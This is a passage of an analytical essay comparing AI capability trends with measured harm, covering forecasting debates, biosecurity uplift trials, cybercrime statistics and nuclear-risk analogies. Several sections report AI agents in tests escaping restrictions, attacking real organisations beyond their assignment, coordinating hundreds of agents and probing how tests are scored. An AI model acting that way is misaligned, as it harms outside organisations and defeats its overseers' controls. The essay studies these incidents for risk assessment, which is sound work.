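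The last two objections concern when to act. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project answers that in early March 2020, some commentators similarly distrusted simple extrapolations from the growth in Covid-19 cases. It also argues that even a danger fifty years away can justify preparation now, citing antibiotic resistance as a problem that earlier generations were too slow to address.

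Covid shows the harm that waiting for certainty can do, but it is less useful as a precedent for extrapolating AI capability. The Covid curve measured infections, which are harms in themselves, so predicting a disaster from it mainly required assuming that the virus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. An AI capability curve doesn't measure harms, so predicting a catastrophe from it requires the further premises about motives and safeguards.

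### Where the disagreement moved

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that deployment isn't the same as adoption. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on a given day. They also cited a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The 12% and the 76% come from surveys with different questions, so they don't directly contradict each other.

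Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that AI's technical development is easier to predict than its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of AI up to 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his social predictions were mostly wrong even about the direction of change, which he conceded.

In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology before "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if developed and deployed within the next decade, and that alignment shouldn't be the only defence. They still disagreed about whether other controls would work on superhuman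 systems.

Given this agreement, if the capability trend is evidence that strong AGI will arrive within ten years, it is also evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting a gradual response. They doubt strong AGI will arrive that soon, because they think it requires slow feedback from the real world and can't emerge from a laboratory alone. They had also written in the guide that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is due to AI, which is some evidence of movement towards recursive self-improvement. But AI can speed up research a great deal while people still do the parts it can't.

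### Adoption in 2026

The 2026 figures suggest that each side was right about the adopters it had in mind. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take thirteen more years to reach every firm. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found faster growth at companies with revenue above $1 billion, where the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Adoption has been much faster at AI companies. Reuters reported in September that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about a quarter of the company's work on its next models, up from under 1% in February.

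Slow adoption elsewhere therefore gives little protection against a danger that begins inside an AI company. It can also make other dangers worse, because defenders are often slow adopters. A hospital may take three years to approve a tool that finds flaws in its own network, while criminals can use such a tool without waiting for approval.

The incidents of 2026 also count against the claim that risk arises mainly at deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations, also during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that giving an agent a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that stricter isolation is the sort of control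 they recommend. But on that definition, the important decisions can come before a product reaches any customer, when few outsiders can intervene.

### When attackers and defenders both improve

Better AI helps defenders as well as attackers, so it isn't obvious who gains when both have more of it. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models the chance that an attack succeeds as a function of what each side invests, and examines how that chance changes as both investments grow. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth favours the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels, a pattern the paper calls offensive-then-defensive scaling. For example, an invader can use gaps along a border until the defending army has enough soldiers to cover all of it.

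A simple example shows how this works for software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each hour of searching gives a searcher a 1% chance of finding any particular flaw. The attacker and the defender search independently for n hours each, and the defender immediately fixes whatever she finds. Each side finds a given flaw with probability p = 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The attacker succeeds if he finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has probability

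1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

| Hours of searching by each side | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 500 | 6% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.1% |

With one hour each, the attacker rarely finds anything. With 100 hours each, both sides find many flaws, but the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. With 1,000 hours each, the defender has almost certainly found them all. If AI steadily multiplies how much both sides can search, the trend first makes a successful attack more likely and then much less likely. Someone who knows only the trend can't tell which part of the table applies.

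The example also shows why a defender doesn't always need to match the attacker's effort. If she has searched for 500 hours, an attacker who searches ten times as long has only about a 6% chance of finding anything she missed, because she has already found almost everything.

Real defenders have a harder job because they have to install each fix on every machine, and programmers keep adding new code with new flaws. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up. This is good advice for defenders still in the middle of the table. The model also fits pathogens poorly, since nobody can make people immune overnight. Other defences can work before anyone releases a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening purchases of materials for biological weapons, because they think restrictions on AI models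 are ineffective when a model can't distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones.

The AI Futures Project makes a more basic objection, that counting investment on each side assumes each side's AI systems are loyal to it. If the defenders' systems are misaligned too, investing more in them may not improve the defence.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A warning can lead people to prevent the harm it describes. In the 1990s, engineers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures followed. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* says the apocalyptic predictions arguably made a repairable problem seem beyond human control. Others regard the small number of failures as proof that the warnings worked. That outcome alone can't settle whether they did,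 because there would also have been few failures if the danger had been exaggerated.

Publishing a forecast of a disaster can make the forecast inaccurate, because people may respond by working to prevent the disaster. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody issues a warning, and publishing a probability q leads people to reduce that risk by a fraction q. The actual probability is then 40% × (1 − q). A forecaster who publishes 40% lowers the risk to 24%, so her forecast is too high. If she publishes 29%, the actual risk is also about 29%. *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that forecasters can in principle allow for reactions in this way.

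A published forecast can stay correct after people react to it only if they react smoothly. If the risk is 40% when nobody acts, and people ignore any forecast below 30% but cut the risk to 10% when they hear a forecast of 30% or more, no published number can be correct, because a low forecast leaves the risk at 40% and a high one reduces it to 10%. The forecaster can still say that the risk is 40% if nobody acts, which remains true even when people do act.

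In a 2016 essay, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, the philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that people tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. He calls this tendency "sleepwalk bias". One of his examples is Karl Marx, who expected the ruling classes to fail to prevent a revolution. Someone who extrapolates AI capability to 2029 but assumes that laws, security budgets and company policies will stay as they are in 2026 may be making the same mistake. This assumption can change the conclusion, as in the earlier example where preparation turned a regular trend into evidence of lower risk.

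Most of Schubert's examples are predictions that failed, though, so we can't use them to estimate how often predictions of disaster fail in general. A forecaster who corrects for sleepwalk bias also has to predict how large the response will be and when it will come. It is no better to assume that people will respond in time just because they ought to.

### Responses that come late, or that competition prevents

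People often respond to a danger only after it has done serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite fire safety in the American garment industry as one of many cases in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. New York tightened its fire laws after the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire killed 146 people in 1911.

The same delay does more harm when technology changes faster. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summarises a common view among people who work on AI safety that superintelligence might compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If that happened, a law that took three years to pass would take effect after thirty years' worth of progress.

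Competition can also prevent a response that everyone involved would like. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic has a reason for this, since pausing alone might put a less careful company in front. But if two close rivals both adopt the rule, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses.

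### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, AI companies did pause some of their work. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on it that didn't meet stronger controls. On 18 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI announced it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

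In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within days.

These pauses are evidence against the assumption that companies will ignore danger when stopping costs them money and no legal order requires it. Anthropic paused some work even though it had withdrawn its general pledge. OpenAI's decision on 7 August was partly a response to what a model might be able to do, and it came before that model had harmed anyone.

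But most of the pauses followed incidents that the companies had failed to prevent and were sometimes slow to discover. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July covered tests going back to April. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon of the best models nearly doubles over such a period. The incidents were small enough that the companies could recover and learn from them, so their response is little evidence of what would happen if the first serious failure were much larger.

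The pauses were also too short to affect the trend much. If every company had stopped improving its models for two weeks, the time horizon would have ended up only about 8% shorter than without the pause. A pause like this can still be very useful if the developer spends it fixing the fault that caused the incident, but it does little for a water company that needs two years to replace its control systems.

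Since October, warnings from inside the industry have grown stronger. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the industry probably had to leave its "default path". Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. If warnings like Wang's lead Congress to act, they may help prevent the outcomes they predict. A legal pause would bind all American developers, so no company would fall behind its domestic rivals by stopping, but it wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

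## AI capability and AI harm measured side by side

Biology and computer crime are the easiest fields in which to compare what AI can do with what people have done with it. In biology, researchers have tested how much AI models know about viruses and watched beginners use the models in a real laboratory. In computing, a British government institute measures how well models can hack, and the FBI adds up what people report losing to online crime. Capability has clearly risen in both fields, but it is much harder to tell whether harm has followed.

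### What models know about viruses

The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about laboratory problems, such as how to fix a failed experiment. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models score 55% to 61%. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties.

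Models also do well at practical tasks on a computer. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents matched or outperformed human experts at tasks such as designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot.

Deciding which experiment to run next is harder for AI agents. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records of real laboratories up to a decision and asked them for the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The criteria came from what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally good idea.

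Nobody in these tests had to do anything with the model's answers, so the tests didn't measure uplift. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who use a model with similar people who don't.

### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public comparison of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial isn't known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off.

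Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

So few people finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have somewhat reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

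Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to similar models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

The 4.16 measures accuracy on questions and computer tasks, the 1.42 measures success at physical tasks, and the participants were different people. The gap therefore doesn't show that two thirds of the uplift is lost in the laboratory, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such estimates directly. There is other evidence for the general pattern, however. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists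 use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

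If AI had doubled the odds of success, about 12% of the AI group, or nine or ten people, should have finished. With so few successes in the internet group, a trial this size would detect a statistically significant effect of that kind only about 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been only 73%. But a fivefold increase in the success rate would have meant about 25 finishers in the AI group, and the researchers would almost certainly have noticed that.

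The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make beginners competent at this work, but weak evidence that they gave no help. It also provides little evidence about other kinds of user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and that a small improvement for a state programme could matter more than a large one for a person working alone.

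Uplift is also different from harm. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical future trial finding a fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so they expected much of the effect to be lost between the laboratory and the outbreak.

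### Would later models do better?

Whether better models would help depends on why the participants failed. If they lacked tacit knowledge (the practical skill that comes from handling cells and equipment), a model with more biological knowledge may not help much. If they failed because the models gave bad advice, better models should help.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This is a good reason not to apply the 1.42 estimate to current models, and Hong and colleagues also warned against treating their results as a worst case.

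But good advice may not be enough. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped.

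Only another laboratory trial can show how much difference the better advice makes. The AI company Reflection says it is in the early stages of running such trials. For now, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an exercise on paper, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Those who used Beam scored 0.4 on average, and those who used Kimi K3, another developer's model, scored 6.6. This suggests that releasing Beam adds little to the danger while Kimi K3 is available, but it doesn't show how much more either model helps than an ordinary search engine.

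### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

Trials with people take months, and by the time the results appear developers have usually released better models. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to predict the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores. They define uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it)

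They would then fit a formula to the trials that researchers have already run,

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where each B is a model's score on a benchmark and each β is an estimate of how much that score matters. A developer could put a new model's scores into the formula and run a trial with people only if the predicted uplift was worryingly high.

Predicting U from benchmark scores is a sensible way to decide which models to test first, but there may not be enough data to rely on it for more than that. Each trial gives one value of U for one model, one group of people and one set of tasks, and a formula with several benchmarks needs many such values. New models also tend to score higher than any model in the old trials, so the formula would have to extrapolate.

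More capable models don't always give more uplift. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's trials, people's written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The next model, Opus 4.6, was generally more capable but slightly less helpful in this test, and it made more critical errors.

The ratio U is unreliable when almost nobody succeeds without AI. If none of 50 people succeed without it and one of 50 succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite value as a warning that AI has made something newly possible, but here it would rest on one person who may have been lucky. They recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be dangerous, such as a fivefold uplift. The trial by Hong and colleagues was large enough for a fivefold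 threshold, but a much larger trial would be needed if a doubling were considered dangerous.

### Hacking skill and money lost

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that AI models are rapidly getting better at hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling about every eight months, and by May 2026 the newest models were ahead of that trend. AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

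Recorded losses from online crime have risen as well. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) adds up the complaints people send to its Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| Year | Reported losses | Increase on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

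Losses in the FBI's figures doubled between 2022 and 2025, while AI models became far better at hacking. But losses grew faster before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022 than they have since. AI may still have had an effect, because losses might have levelled off after 2022 without it. We can't tell from the FBI's figures whether they would have.

Criminals have also had opportunities besides AI, such as cryptocurrency, which was involved in more than half of the losses in 2025. Much of the cryptocurrency investment fraud comes from organised groups in Southeast Asia, which force victims of human trafficking to run the scams. If such a group replaced its captive workers with chatbots, the losses might hardly change.

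A more basic problem with the comparison is that AISI measures hacking, while the FBI's total consists mostly of fraud. Cyber-enabled fraud, in which somebody uses the internet to deceive or steal from a victim, made up 85% of losses in 2025. Losses from what the FBI calls cyber threats, such as data breaches and ransomware, came to about $518 million, or 2.5% of the total. If AI doubled those losses, the total would rise by only 2.5%. The FBI also leaves lost business and the cost of repairs out of its ransomware figure, which was $32 million. A ransomware attack that stopped a hospital from treating patients for a week might therefore add almost nothing to the total.

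In 2025 the FBI began to label complaints that mention AI. It counted 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of total reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, while the AI-related ransomware complaints listed no losses.

The label can be wrong in both directions. Some victims don't realise that the voice on the telephone was artificial. Others may mention AI when they would have lost the money to an ordinary scam anyway. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and the $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams shows how many victims don't notice AI, but the gap would be the same if most of those scams didn't use AI. The label is also new, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

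CyberScoop points out that many victims never complain to the FBI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate that allows for these unreported losses. The estimate is about seven times the FBI's total, and it rose by almost the same percentage in 2025. But the federation based its estimate on the FBI's data, so the similar growth isn't independent evidence.

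### The break-ins of 2026

Attacks by AI agents on outside organisations are easier to attribute to AI than losses from fraud are. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported that in the break-ins by Anthropic's models, malicious code from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. Later that month, OpenAI said its agents had also probed US government websites.

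As Amodei said, the known damage from the OpenAI attack was small, but we can't compare his judgement with the FBI's figures, which record what victims say they lost. An organisation that spends a month checking its systems after a break-in has been harmed, even if the intruder took nothing.

These incidents change the evidence about how AI systems behave and whether safeguards work. AI agents at two leading companies have now attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In 2025 it was still reasonable to doubt that this would happen. Such attacks may become more common as models improve. According to The Next Web, AISI found that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

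The incidents are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than the break-ins alone would be, because the damage was small. As an invented example, suppose a pessimist had given a 90% chance that AI agents would break into a real company by the end of 2026, and an optimist had given 30%. A break-in would triple the odds of the pessimist's view relative to the optimist's. But suppose the pessimist had also given a 60% chance that the damage from a break-in would be small, and the optimist had given 90%. Small damage would then multiply those odds by two thirds, so the two facts together would only double them. Someone who hears only about the break-ins will therefore update too far towards the pessimist, or too far towards the optimist if they hear only that the damage was minimal.

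### Why incident counts are a poor measure of harm

Several organisations keep lists of AI incidents, and their counts are rising. One of these lists, the AI Incident Database, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*. Such lists are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but they have serious faults as a measure of how fast harm is growing.

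A list of AI incidents contains only those that somebody noticed and reported. Journalists now write more about AI, so an accident that would have gone unreported in 2020 may now appear in several newspapers. Companies may also look harder for incidents after a scandal. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, so a chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden increase in July, even though the tests went back to April.

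The people who keep a list also have to decide what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as about 700, one for each agent involved, and a fake video of a politician could count as one incident or as a new one each time somebody shared it. These choices may change from year to year. The FBI's figures have jumps that are hard to explain by crime alone. For example, phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. A change in how people filed complaints or how the FBI sorted them seems likely to explain part of the rise, though scammers may also have sent far more phishing messages to older people.

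Even a complete list of incidents would not show how many times people used AI. If incidents rise by 56% while use triples, each use has become about half as likely to cause an incident. The total harm has still grown, which matters to the victims, but it would be wrong to infer that the systems are becoming more dangerous to use. A simple count also gives a chatbot's rude answer the same weight as a break-in at a company.

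### Estimating rare behaviour before release

Developers would prefer to find dangerous behaviour before it appears on a list of incidents, but this is difficult because they test a model thousands of times and customers then use it many millions of times.

If a model misbehaves in a fraction r of tasks, the chance that n independent tests show no misbehavior is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when r is about 3/n. So after 10,000 tests without a problem, a developer can be fairly confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 3 tasks in 10,000. But if the model does 100 million tasks a day, it could still misbehave in up to 30,000 of them.

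*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, describes a way to get more out of a small test. Instead of recording only whether a model misbehaves, they estimate the probability that each query would make it misbehave. A language model calculates a probability for each piece of text it could produce next, so researchers can work out the probability of a particular dangerous answer even if the model never gives it during the test. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Their method amounts to fitting

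−ln p(n) = c · n^(−k)

where p(n) is the probability that the worst of n queries produces the behaviour, and researchers estimate c and k from the test.

Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing instructions for a chemical weapon, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. In the formula, the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ and then to 10^(−4.5). The worst of a million queries has about a 1 in 340 chance. The developer would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong in the test, but could still predict that a determined user will find a query that produces the instructions when repeated a few hundred times.

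Jones and colleagues usefully forecast behaviours that included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This is one of the few cases where researchers have predicted something closer to harm than to capability. The forecasts assume that customers' queries will resemble those in the test, but people who want to misuse a model will look for queries that the developer didn't think of. A model that recognises tests could also behave better in them than it does afterwards.

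When agents work together, their failures may not be independent. If each of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking Hugging Face, about one would have done so. About 700 did, and METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Testing agents one at a time could therefore make an attack by hundreds of them look practically impossible.

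## Capability and harm in other technologies

The record of AI incidents is short, but people have been trying to forecast the harm from other technologies for much longer. In each case below, someone had a trend in what a technology could do, or in how much people used it, and tried to predict the damage that would follow. Some of the forecasts were very accurate, and one was about nine times too high. Their accuracy had surprisingly little to do with how regular the trend was.

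### Nuclear reactors

By 1975 about 50 large nuclear power plants were running in the United States, and the government expected about 100 by 1980. None had released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident, so officials couldn't estimate the danger by counting accidents. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, to calculate the danger by working from the failures of individual components. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor safety in 1975, published his team's work that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*.

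The team used fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system, such as emergency cooling, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one valve that both depend on. Each pump fails to start 1 time in 100, and the valve sticks 1 time in 10,000. Both pumps fail together 1 time in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). Including the valve, the system fails about 2 times in 10,000.

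An event tree works forwards from an initial fault. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, and cooling then fails 2 times in 10,000, the core melts by this path about twice in 10 million reactor-years. Rasmussen's team did this for thousands of paths and added up the results. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once in 200 years for 100 reactors, and that the true probability could be up to five times higher or lower.

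Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the parts fail independently. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, notes that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, because three subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years. He also considers Fukushima's 13 backup generators. If each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 at once. If a flood that size comes once in 1,000 years, the yearly chance of losing those 12 together is about 1 in 1,000, and a fourteenth generator in the same place would hardly change it.

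Reviewers had noticed this problem long before. In a statement to Congress, Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, accepted the findings of a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but found its error bounds "greatly understated", partly because the study's team hadn't been able to quantify failures with a common cause. The NRC stopped regarding the overall estimate as reliable. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and that its error bars were 13 times too narrow.

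Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Wellock recounts in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and that both played a part in the accident. Rasmussen's study had been right about how reactors fail, which brought its methods back into favour, even though people still distrusted its estimate of the overall risk.

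The worldwide record suggests that the estimate of one in 20,000 was too low. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or one in 1,906. At one in 20,000, we would expect fewer than one. Even if we count the three meltdowns at Fukushima as a single accident, leaving six, the chance of six or more at that rate would be only about 1 in 7,000. Makers of newer reactors claimed rates below one in a million, which fit the record even less well. Raju finds that these claims are inconsistent with the record even if safety improved rapidly over time.

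Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, object that a worldwide average treats all reactors as interchangeable. Chernobyl's reactor differed greatly from American ones, and Rasmussen's team had studied only American designs. The American record is one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, there was a 17% chance of at least one accident in that time, so the record neither refutes his estimate nor does much to confirm it. Siu and his colleagues calculate that the record is consistent with rates from about one accident in 100,000 reactor-years to one in 1,250.

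Additional years of reactor operation improve the estimate slowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2025) puts the total at about 20,200 reactor-years by the end of 2024. With no new meltdowns, Raju's average falls to about one in 2,500 reactor-years. Engineers have much better data on components such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates in risk assessments generally agree with those counts.

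A core melt also does not necessarily harm the public. Raju includes Three Mile Island among accidents with large releases, but according to Siu and his co-authors it released about one two-millionth as much radioactive iodine as Chernobyl. Accidents also vary enormously in cost. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that safety assessments underestimate the frequency of nuclear events costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. In the real data, accidents become rarer as the cost rises, but much more slowly than the assessments imply. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) assembled more than three times as many accidents as studies that relied on the official severity scale. The larger sample gives a better estimate of this pattern, though most of the total damage still comes from a handful of events.

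### Asteroids

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that 100 reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an accident with 1,000 or more deaths, and noted that a meteorite was just as likely to kill that many Americans. But scientists estimate the meteorite risk much more simply. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls asteroid impacts an exception among existential risks, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and we can extend that pattern to impacts nobody has seen.

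In a 2002 paper, *The flux of small near-Earth objects colliding with the Earth*, Peter Brown and colleagues used satellites that had recorded about 300 objects exploding in the atmosphere over eight and a half years. Their results fit

N = 3.7 · E^(−0.9)

where N is the number of impacts per year with an energy of at least E kilotons of TNT. A tenfold increase in energy makes an impact about eight times rarer. For 10 megatons, roughly the size of the explosion that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908, the formula gives about one impact in 1,000 years. Telescope counts of larger asteroids give a similar pattern, which is important because the satellites saw nothing nearly that big.

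The extrapolation isn't perfect. After an object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 with the energy of about 500 kilotons of TNT, Brown and another team argued that objects a few tens of metres across might hit the Earth up to ten times as often as people had thought. But scientists could correct the estimate by counting more asteroids, without having to predict any reaction to their work.

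Scientists estimated the damage separately, using data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin farming worldwide. They used a physical theory to relate an impact's size to its harm, and small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur.

### Climate

Climate change has a longer chain, which starts with carbon dioxide emissions and ends with damage to people and the economy. People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year. If it all stayed in the air, every 7.8 billion tonnes would raise the concentration by one part per million. The oceans and plants absorb a little over half, so the concentration rises by 2 to 3 parts per million a year. Scientists are less sure how much the oceans and plants will absorb in a hotter world.

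The warming that eventually follows is roughly

ΔT = S · log₂(C/C₀)

where C is the concentration, C₀ is the concentration before industry (about 280 parts per million), and S is the warming from each doubling. In 1979 a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated S at between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. In its *Sixth Assessment Report* (2021), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Four decades of research had halved the range without moving its centre.

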